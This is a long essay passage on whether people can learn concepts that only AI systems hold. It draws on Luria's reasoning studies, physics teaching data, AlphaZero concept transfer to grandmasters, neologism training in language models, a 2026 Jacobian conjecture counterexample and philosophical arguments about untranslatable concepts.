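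In one problem, an interviewer told a 37-year-old villager that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. The interviewer then asked what colour the bears there were. The villager replied that he had seen only a black bear, and that people like him talked only about what they had seen. When pressed, he said he might believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear himself. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears must be white.

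Luria concluded that villagers without schooling reasoned well about matters they knew but hadn't learned to use syllogisms. They distrusted premises from outside their own experience and took general statements as particular ones, so they treated a syllogism as three unrelated sentences. Participants with some education gave the expected answers immediately, although even the trainee teachers had typically studied for only two or three years beforehand. Luria took this as evidence that social change could quickly produce new ways of thinking.

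But the villager reasoned well when he refused. He had a general rule, that one shouldn't make claims about things one hasn't seen, and applied it correctly to bears in Novaya Zemlya. Michael Cole, who edited the English translation of Luria's study, preferred to say that people had begun to apply their existing ways of thinking to a new kind of problem. Cole (1976) also recalls in *Foreword* that Soviet critics objected in 1934 that the findings could be taken as an insult to the villagers.

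The cause of the difference between the groups is also unclear. Burnett and Medin (2008), in *Reasoning Across Cultures*, point out that the groups differed in schooling, literacy, work and much else, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Dias, Roazzi and Harris tested Cole's kind of explanation more directly in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (2005). They gave problems to illiterate adults and adults with limited schooling, using premises that were unfamiliar or contradicted everyday experience. With little prompting, both groups relied on what they knew, as Luria's villagers had. When the researchers asked them to imagine that the premises described a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. Burnett and Medin add that schooled participants still did better than unschooled ones, so schooling, or something that goes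 with it, probably makes this kind of reasoning easier.

The apparent lack of logic was therefore largely unfamiliarity with the convention of accepting a stranger's premises for the sake of argument. Someone who failed to explain a machine's concept to people could make the same mistake and conclude that people can't understand it. The villager's caution would also be reasonable toward a machine whose claims he couldn't check.

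### Six thousand physics students

Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and teachers have had centuries to improve the explanation. Yet many beginners still think that a ball thrown upwards keeps rising because the force of the throw is still pushing it. In Newton's theory, gravity is the only force on the ball after it leaves the hand, if we ignore air resistance.

*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) measured how far teaching changes such ideas. The physicist Richard Hake collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students in American schools, colleges and universities. The students took a multiple-choice test of basic concepts before and after each course. Many of the wrong options came from interviews with students, and they are so tempting that someone with thoroughly non-Newtonian ideas may score below the 20% expected from guessing.

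Hake compared the courses by their normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class actually made:

g = (final average − initial average) / (100 − initial average)

| Type of course | Courses | Students | Average gain | Final score of a class that starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, mostly lectures | 14 | 2,084 | 0.23 | 61.5% |
| Interactive, with discussion and immediate feedback | 48 | 4,458 | 0.48 | 74% |

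Gains were below 0.3 in every traditional course and above 0.3 in 41 of the 48 interactive ones. Gains didn't vary systematically with initial scores, so differences in those scores can't explain the result. But Hake had asked teachers to send in their data, and teachers with disappointing results were less likely to do so. The teachers also chose their own methods, and enthusiastic ones may have been more likely to choose interaction. The survey is therefore evidence that interactive courses can do much better than lectures, but weaker evidence that they usually double the gain. Results published up to 2014 confirm the advantage in large and small classes, and for students with high and low prior knowledge.

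These students had textbooks, good notation, a grade to work for and plenty of falling objects to observe. Their main difficulty was that they already had a concept of force, and it gave different answers from Newton's. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that rival theories can even lack a common language for comparing them. A clear lecture does little to change the old concept, because students can use it to interpret the lecturer's words. This is much harder to do after they have made a prediction, defended it to a classmate and discovered that it is wrong.

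Even with the best methods, no course reached a gain of 0.7, so a class starting at 50% would have finished below 85%. When people say that humanity understands Newtonian mechanics, they mean that some people understand it well and others can learn it with effort. Humanity can understand an idea in this sense even if most people never do.

### What made the ideas hard?

The cases involve several obstacles, and different things removed them.

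| Obstacle | Clearest example | What removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite concepts | Galois's groups | Decades of work by specialists, and then textbooks |
| Poor notation or presentation | Galois's brevity and Cauchy's rival terms | Liouville's edition and Jordan's synthesis |
| No demonstration at hand | The sketch of an air conditioner | Running the machine |
| No motive to learn | Grassmann's theory | New uses for it |
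| An older concept in the way | Force in introductory physics | Interactive teaching, in part |
| An unfamiliar convention | Luria's riddle about the bears | Some schooling, or a suitable prompt |

Time helped only because, in the meantime, people invented intermediate concepts, settled on a notation and found applications. Students don't have to repeat this work, so they can now learn in months what Serret took almost twenty years to present in full. Teachers can then pass on the prerequisites and, with more difficulty, replace an older concept, but they can't do much for someone who sees no reason to learn.

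Some of these obstacles would probably be smaller for a machine's concepts than they were for Grassmann's. If a system used an unfamiliar concept to predict which drugs will work, successful predictions would show that the concept is useful, and the profits would give people a reason to learn it. A machine could also answer questions from thousands of learners at once, whereas Galois died before anyone took his theory seriously. Missing prerequisites could be a bigger obstacle, because a machine may have built an unfamiliar concept on many others that nobody has ever taught.

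### What history can support

These cases are encouraging for those who think machine concepts can be translated. Capable people found the work of Galois and Grassmann incomprehensible, but the difficulty was temporary. Someone from the 11th century had much the same kind of brain as the inventor of the air conditioner. Both analogies therefore describe a lack of knowledge rather than a limit on what people can learn, so they are poor evidence that any concept is permanently out of reach. An explanation's failure today is only weak evidence that every explanation would fail.

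The fact that these thinkers and their readers had the same kind of brain also weakens the optimists' case, because a human mind had already grasped every idea in these examples. Galois began serious mathematics at 15 and submitted his memoir at 19, so a person, admittedly a brilliant one, could get from school algebra to his theory in about four years. We have no such guarantee for a concept that a network forms from more data than anyone could examine in a lifetime. Learning it might be quick, since a learner doesn't need to repeat the training, but history gives no upper limit on how long it could take.

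The record is also biased towards success. If people had written down a thousand ideas as difficult as Galois's and only 50 had ever been understood, historians would describe the 50, and most of the other 950 would be lost or forgotten. Some might survive in archives, but an idea that nobody understands is hard to tell apart from a mistake. If Liouville had not looked at Galois's papers, the Academy's files would have recorded only an unclear submission by a young man who had twice failed to get into the École Polytechnique. So we can't use the famous cases to estimate how often difficult ideas come to be understood. Luria and Hake avoid this bias because they tested people on ideas chosen in advance, but many people already understood those ideas.

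The slow spread of new ideas is another problem. Group theory took about a quarter of a century to get from Liouville's edition to Jordan's book, and Grassmann's theory took longer to become widely known. Mathematicians could wait because nothing urgent depended on either theory. They also had only a few such theories to absorb at a time, whereas AI systems already produce proofs faster than people can digest them. Even if each of a machine's concepts could be taught, people might fall further behind every year.

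History is also a poor guide to teaching when the teacher may be unreliable. Jordan could check Galois's theorems for himself, and physics students can test what they are taught by dropping a ball. If only a machine has a concept, people who learn it from the machine may learn a plausible substitute instead. Tests like Hake's offer some protection, because they require learners to apply a concept to new situations and include the answers that a misunderstanding would produce. To write such a test for a machine's concept, people would need cases where the concept and its plausible substitutes lead to different predictions, and a way to check which prediction is right without relying on the machine.

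## Can people be taught concepts that only a machine has?

People can probably be taught at least some of these concepts, but the evidence is limited. In the most direct test so far, four of the world's best chess players found more of a superhuman program's moves after studying examples of its concepts. The test was small and had no control group, so the players may have learned the concepts or only picked up a useful hint.

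### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search then tries out sequences of moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack.

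They assumed that a concept is a direction in the activations, and that a good plan usually has a concept behind it. Before AlphaZero settles on a line of play, its search also explores worse lines and rejects them. Schut and colleagues looked for the simplest direction v that separates the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t) at every step t

Here z is the activation after t moves, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the entries in v, so minimising it sets most of them to zero. Suppose each activation has only two entries, and the activations are (3, 1) then (4, 0) along the chosen line, and (1, 2) then (2, 3) along the rejected one. The first entry is higher on the chosen line both times, so v = (1, 0) satisfies the condition. A list of zeros would also satisfy it as written, so the condition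 needs a minimum margin to be useful. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Finding such a direction proves little by itself. The activations in the chosen layer have 16,384 entries, and some direction in a space that large can nearly always satisfy a few dozen comparisons between lines. Most of the work was therefore filtering the directions found.

Schut and colleagues used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, which favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of the positions that fitted the concept. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts that passed, the student learned much faster from these positions than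 from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates, so the study selected the concepts that were easiest to teach. The figure doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because many of the removed candidates may have fitted only a single position.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games. The activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. A concept passed if the main directions in AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction more accurately than the same number of main directions in human games. This removed another 27.1%, so about 175 out of every 10,000 candidates would survive both filters. However, the test measures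 what appears in human games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters

The players were all current or former world champions in classical, blitz or women's chess. Schut and colleagues chose them because the best players seemed most likely to be able to learn something beyond existing human knowledge. Each player first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's chosen moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions shared a concept.

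The final version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the scores. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

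All four improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each of the ten changes had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly significant. That standard error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 whole puzzles from eight increases and two decreases implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real but much less certain than the published figure suggests, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

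### Did they learn the concepts?

On one of the concepts, the score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In one of its positions, the natural move is to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop further forward, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the good square. The only difference is that Black's pawn has moved, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. In another of the concept's positions, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare for pushing a pawn in front of its own king, something players normally avoid.

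It isn't obvious what these two plans have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but admit that their description may not capture it. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and I doubt anyone could use it to predict AlphaZero's move.

 

The players therefore got no translation that stated the concept in familiar terms. If they learned it, they did so by seeing enough examples, as students learn chess patterns from puzzles.

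The players may simply have learned to choose odd moves over natural ones. Suppose that in each puzzle a player considers one natural move and one odd one, and that AlphaZero's choice is the natural move in 25% of puzzles, the odd one in 47%, and something else in the rest. A player who switched from natural moves to odd ones would improve from 25% to 47%, reproducing the overall result without learning any concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas routinely. That is a fair point, but it doesn't rule the possibility out.

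A control would show whether the players learned particular concepts or only picked up a general hint. Each player could study examples of some concepts and then be tested on those and on others. A general hint would raise both scores, while learning a particular concept would mainly raise the score for that concept. The experiment with the student network included a comparison of this kind, using random positions, but the one with people didn't.

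The scores may also understate what the players learned. According to the 2023 version, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final test but chose a different one, perhaps out of habit. Habit may also explain some outright failures. For example, one concept involved taking space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round position but rejected the right move in the final round because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

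Schut and colleagues suspect that much of the difference between AlphaZero and people comes from when they apply ideas. Human players learn rules such as "bring your king to safety", and these rules affect which ideas they consider. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but combining them in that position was surprising. The grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", but they could follow the reasons once they had the calculations. So these concepts were probably close to ones the players already had.

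### Teaching the model a new word

Chess players could learn from examples because they knew how to recognise a good position. In most fields, people would also want to talk about a machine's concepts. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave a language model new words for concepts and then asked it what the words meant (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*).

The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and gave it the input vector, or embedding, of an unrelated word such as "accurate". They then trained only that embedding. Each question in the training data was followed by a request for, say, a "~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. The data also included answers of the desired kind, and ordinary answers for comparison.

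Let G be how much training has raised the log-probability of the desired answer, and B how much it has raised that of the ordinary one. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β(G − B)) − log σ(βG)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term rewards preferring the desired answer to the ordinary one, and the second rewards making the desired answer more probable outright. At the start G and B are both zero, so the loss is 1.39. With β at 0.2, raising G to 10 and lowering B to −5 would reduce it to 0.18.

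After training, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word and gave it a questionnaire about what such answers are like. Another model, Gemini, condensed the replies into one description. To test a description, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect, which they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each method closed.

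| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

It is striking that Gemma's own descriptions worked this well, because it had never been told what the words were for. It described wrong answers as "like a digital shrug". But Gemma sometimes showed the behaviour while answering the questionnaire, so Gemini may have worked out part of the description from examples. Hewitt says in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

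### Give me a "lack" answer

Hewitt and colleagues use the term machine-only synonyms for words that affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect from their meaning. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

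"Lack" closed about 65% of the gap to single-sentence answers, while "record", another candidate from Gemma, closed none of it, so the effect isn't just a reaction to any odd noun. The effect also transferred to Gemini, which shows that the association isn't limited to one small model, although both models come from Google and may have been trained on similar data.

A machine-only synonym is different from a machine-only concept. People already understand brevity, and only its link to the word "lack" is unfamiliar. But the example shows that plug-in evaluation, like the reconstruction score of an NLA, doesn't measure whether a description would inform people. "Lack" scores well in plug-in evaluation, yet someone who read that word would probably not predict short answers.

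The main experiments also started from concepts that people had chosen and could describe. A possible exception, closer to a concept that only a machine has, was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples instead. The experiment tested whether Gemma could apply the concept, but not whether people could learn to recognise it.

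### Are new words necessary?

Hewitt and colleagues argued for new words in an earlier position paper because they expect familiar ones to mislead people about what a machine represents. Researchers named the neuron that tracked whether a reviewer was pleased "sentiment", so people may assume that it matches their own idea of sentiment. A name such as "sentiment-M" would remind them that it might not.

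People often learn something new without naming it, by combining things they know in a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept this way, but they think the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", you would have to explain what you meant every time, and you couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

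Even if existing words are enough in principle, people would need new ones to learn a long chain of concepts that build on one another, much as mathematicians needed the word "group". Suppose that each definition takes 100 words, including ten uses of the previous concept's name. Three definitions then take 300 words. Replacing every name with its full definition would lengthen the second to 1,090 words, the third to 10,990 and a fourth to 109,990, which is longer than most novels.

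For simple concepts, ordinary English does just as well. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained new words on another model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When both new words were used together, the figure for child-suitable answers fell to 23.4%, so the new words didn't always combine as ordinary ones do. But the comparison favours English, because the researchers used the same instructions to generate the training answers. A fairer test would start with a concept that nobody had described, such as one of AlphaZero's.

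Naming a concept doesn't explain it. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish referring to a machine's concept from understanding it, and claim that new words solve only the first problem. If someone had given Galois's referees the word "group" without the theory, they would have understood his memoir no better. A new word trained as an embedding has the same limitation, since the model can use it correctly while people know only that it has some effect. New words are most useful once people have examples or definitions to attach to them.

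### A counterexample that anyone can check

Mathematics in 2026 provided a different kind of case, where people could check a machine's result before they understood it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture was that different inputs then give different outputs however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map can reverse the process.

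On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Fable. Monash Lens took the headline of its article, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, from his post. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that computer-checked proofs appeared the same day.

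The counterexample maps three numbers, x, y and z, to three others. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which for the second input is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

None of this explains why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao wrote that the construction looks like "a massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 coefficients must be zero, but a typical polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao then rebuilt the example to make it look as little like a miracle as possible.

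His version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. If the cubic is (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), L could be any of the three factors, with Q as the product of the other two. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, which is the failure required for the counterexample.

Inputs that are close together still give different outputs, as long as L and Q don't share a root. If L has the root 1 and Q has the roots 2 and 3, a slight change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, so you can still tell which one came from L. Tao ensures there is no shared root by requiring the resultant to equal 1, since the resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. This also rules out doubling L and halving Q, which would give the same cubic.

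L and Q have five coefficients between them. Fixing the resultant leaves four dimensions, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic leaves three, which matches the three coefficients of the cubic that can still vary. The remaining step is to show that the allowed inputs form ordinary three-dimensional space after a polynomial change of coordinates. Tao verified by explicit calculation that they do if one chooses the right kind of condition on the cubic, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that step.

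Tao's explanation of the counterexample required no new concept. Factoring, roots and resultants have been standard algebra for well over a century, but people hadn't found the right way to combine them. Tao posted his account a day after the announcement, drawing on explanations that others had already found and using an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations. This supports the view that some surprising machine results translate easily into human terms. But his account doesn't explain how Fable found the counterexample, and the model may have used quite different ideas.

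### Proof and understanding

A short formula is also unusually easy to digest. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other Fields Medallists. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Traditionally, mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying a solution until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers will crowd out this work, and that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" without people willing to develop them.

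In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, pointed out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which is too long for any one person to absorb. He argued that groups of people could interpret machine proofs in the same way and choose which ones were worth the effort. This is a good defence of using a result without understanding it, but a weaker answer to someone who wants to learn the machine's concepts, because people can use a theorem reliably without knowing why it is true.

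M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about the value of understanding but asked why anyone should assume that AI will become very good at proving things but stay bad at explaining them. Tao's use of a chatbot gives Doğan's doubt some support. Still, the medallists' concern is partly about people. Even a perfect explanation needs readers with the time and motivation to study it, and students may be less motivated if a machine can already solve the problems.

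The harder test will come if AI starts to supply new concepts as well as proofs. Plus Magazine reports that one of the 2026 Fields medallists expects AI to propose "insightful definitions" within a few years. Mathematicians would have an advantage over the grandmasters, because a mathematical definition has to be written in terms that people already know. They could check that the definition was coherent and work through examples, even if they took much longer to see why anyone would want it.

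## Could some concepts be beyond any human explanation?

Some concepts may be beyond any human explanation, but nobody has found one. The best-known arguments that people can understand everything have gaps, and so do the arguments that they can't. Much of the disagreement is about concepts that people could use with a computer's help but never hold in their heads.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define an alien concept as one that matters to a machine's computation but is fundamentally incomprehensible to people. They contrast this idea with the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which in its strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form holds that they can understand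 most of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both forms as conjectures, offer no arguments for them, and invite others to prove or refute them. They leave the complexity class undefined, and a narrow enough class would make the strong form trivially true. They mean fairly short explanations, whose length grows more slowly than the number of weights in the network. People may use memory aids and other tools to understand them, and take as much time as they need. The principle doesn't require networks and people to arrive at the same concepts independently, so it could be true even if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is false.

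### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", which *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (2024) glosses as entities that can generate explanations on any possible subject. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces the passage. His argument is roughly this:

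1. If people couldn't understand something, they would lack either speed and memory or some other kind of ability.
2. Paper and computers can make up for a lack of speed and memory.
3. If no such aid could help, that part of the world would have no explanation.
4. Every part of the world has an explanation.
5. So people can understand every part of the world.

The weakest premise is that whatever people can't understand, even with aids, has no explanation. Some other mind might have an explanation that people can't use. Deutsch compares a realm that only superhumans could explain to the myth of Persephone. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee would conclude that quantum theory was a myth. Deutsch would presumably reply that chimpanzees aren't universal explainers, since he thinks people became universal in a single jump. The argument then depends on whether that jump happened, which is hard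 for people to check because, as one participant in the discussion pointed out, they can't think of the things that are beyond their thinking.

An analogy with computers makes the jump more plausible. A cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory, because both are universal computers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that minds might be universal in a similar way. The analogy would give the following argument:

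1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, if it has enough time and memory.
2. A person with enough paper is a universal computer.
3. Anyone who carries out a machine's computations can thereby understand its concepts.
4. So a person with enough time and paper can understand any machine's concepts.

The problem with this argument is the step from computing something to understanding it, and it isn't clear that Deutsch himself would accept that step. One participant in the discussion imagines calculating a value of the Ackermann function by hand. The function has a short definition but grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and someone could write them all down without any sense of the result. Another participant points out that they could have learned the rules of Boolean logic in kindergarten and then performed every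 operation in a long computation without knowing why.

Deutsch attributes the remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I" to Einstein. The pencil helped Einstein because he could take in the important results and reason further with them. If a result is too large to take in, writing it down doesn't solve the problem.

### Would we recognise an untranslatable scheme?

Donald Davidson took a different approach. Philosophers often describe people as having a conceptual scheme, a system of categories that organises their experience. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, identified schemes with languages, counting languages that translate into each other as one scheme. He then argued that we can't make sense of a scheme that is wholly untranslatable:

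1. To count as a conceptual scheme, a language must be largely true.
2. We understand truth in another language only through translation into a language we know.
3. So we can't make sense of a scheme that is largely true but wholly untranslatable.

The link between truth and translation comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German, for instance, should imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German sentence.

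Davidson also considered a chain of translators, in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating at all. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. Anyone who relied on one AI system to interpret a more advanced one would have the same worry.

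We may be able to understand truth without translation. *In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) points out that children learn a first language without having another to translate it into, and that bilingual people don't translate in their heads. A machine's successful predictions are also evidence that it represents something true, even before anyone can say what.

Davidson's argument would give optimists little support even if it were sound. He accepted that translation can fail in places, because the parts that do translate make the failure intelligible. A network that shares most everyday concepts with people but has some of its own would be such a case. He thought, though, that nothing could force us to attribute the difference to concepts rather than beliefs. If a friend calls a ketch a yawl, which is a similar boat, the friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word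 differently. But he also wrote that if we can't intelligibly say that schemes differ, we can't say that they are all one either.

### Learning without translating

Thomas Kuhn offers a better reason for optimism. According to Wray's *Kuhn on Translation* (2024), Kuhn at first described scientists on either side of a revolution as members of different language communities who had to become translators. By the time of *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he held that "Acquiring a new language is not the same as translating from it", and that success at learning a language doesn't guarantee success at translating it.

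For example, many 18th-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. They used "dephlogisticated air" for air with so little phlogiston that it could absorb a lot more, which made things burn fiercely in it. Sometimes this air was what we now call oxygen. But "oxygen" isn't a translation, because the old term describes air that has lost phlogiston, and modern chemistry has no equivalent for phlogiston. You can still learn to use both old terms from an explanation like this one.

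This also answers one of Davidson's complaints, that Kuhn used modern English to describe ideas that supposedly couldn't be translated into it. Sankey explains that the old terms have no equivalents in the vocabulary of modern chemistry, but English is larger than that vocabulary and can describe both theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* adds that the translation failures Kuhn had in mind affect small groups of terms that scientists define in terms of each other. A learner therefore has to learn the whole group together.

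A concept can therefore be untranslatable without being alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts both as incomprehensible and as "effectively untranslatable", but people could use examples and practice to learn a concept that has no equivalent in their present vocabulary. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have done this. But Kuhn's examples all came from other people, so they don't show that a person could learn every language a machine might use.

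### Closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans can never grasp some explanations. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of it. A monkey may be able to grasp things a rat can't, but presumably can't grasp electrons. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but could never form the concept of an atom. He argues that people are in the same position when they wonder how the brain produces consciousness.

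Being baffled by something is not a reliable sign that people can never understand it. McGinn concedes that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He notes that the philosopher John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond people, and seems to have been wrong.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish two limits that McGinn treats as one. People might be unable to produce a true theory, or they might be able to produce one but unable to grasp it intuitively. They think McGinn's evidence, which is mostly about how confusing certain problems feel, concerns only intuitive grasp. For instance, people can't picture Grassmann's two planes that meet at a single point, but they can calculate with them.

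The comparison with animals shows that minds can have limits without noticing them, but it doesn't show where the human limits are. Boudry gives the example of a dog, which will never understand prime numbers. A dog can't follow a definition of them either, whereas people can follow definitions of things they can't picture, and can build machines to do the parts they find difficult. If some concepts are beyond people, this may be because the explanation is too long to use, even though people can follow each part of it.

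### Definitions too long to grasp

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), the newest case for limits on human explanation, starts by counting a network's properties. It treats any way of dividing the network's possible internal states into two groups as a property, so a network with N states has 2ᴺ of them. A network with just 20 on/off units has about a million states, and so about 2 to the power of a million properties. Giving each property a different description, using a vocabulary of 50,000 words, would take texts of about 67,000 words, the length of a novel. If there were infinitely many states, some properties would have no finite description.

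This counting argument doesn't show that networks have concepts people can't describe, because a network can't use most of these properties either. A network with a thousand 16-bit weights has at most 2^16,000 possible settings, a tiny fraction of the number of properties, 2^1,000,000. The weights are also a finite description of every distinction the network makes. Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting can't determine which properties trained networks use.

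A complete description of a network can still be useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has a "straightforward explanation" of each output, which is a record of every step in the calculation and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. But a network with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for each token. Someone who checked one per second would need 32 years, and would probably learn very little about why the network produced that token.

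Long definitions of a single concept have the same problem. Suppose a machine labels some blood samples "drell", and the label predicts very well which patients a new drug will help. The definition of drell has 2,000 lines. In a typical line, you multiply measurements 12, 877 and 1,406 together, then multiply the result by 0.03. A sample is drell if the results from all the lines add up to more than 50.

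A clerk with a calculator who spends 20 seconds on each line can classify a sample correctly in about 11 hours. The clerk understands every line but can't guess whether the next sample will be drell. The clerk also can't say in general what happens if measurement 12 rises, because the effect depends on the other measurements. A computer could classify the sample instantly, which would make the concept useful to doctors but no easier to understand.

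The 2,000 lines might just be a long way to describe a patient whose liver breaks down the drug slowly. The concept would then be easy to explain once somebody noticed this. No general procedure can prove that a long definition has no short equivalent, so we may be unable to rule one out.

They also have a positive reason to expect shorter definitions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks that do well on new cases have learned some structure in the data, and structure makes a shorter description possible. A network could instead memorise a random table of a million yes-or-no answers, and nearly all such tables have no short description, but memorising one wouldn't help with new cases. Even the shorter description may be too long, though. If a terabyte of data had a perfect summary a thousandth as long, the summary would still run to about 170 million words, which would take nearly six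 working years to read.

Learning a concept's prerequisites can also take longer than a lifetime. If a concept depended on 200,000 others, and each took an hour to learn, a student working 2,000 hours a year would need a century. A team could divide the work, but then no single person would understand the concept.

### The salesperson's tricks

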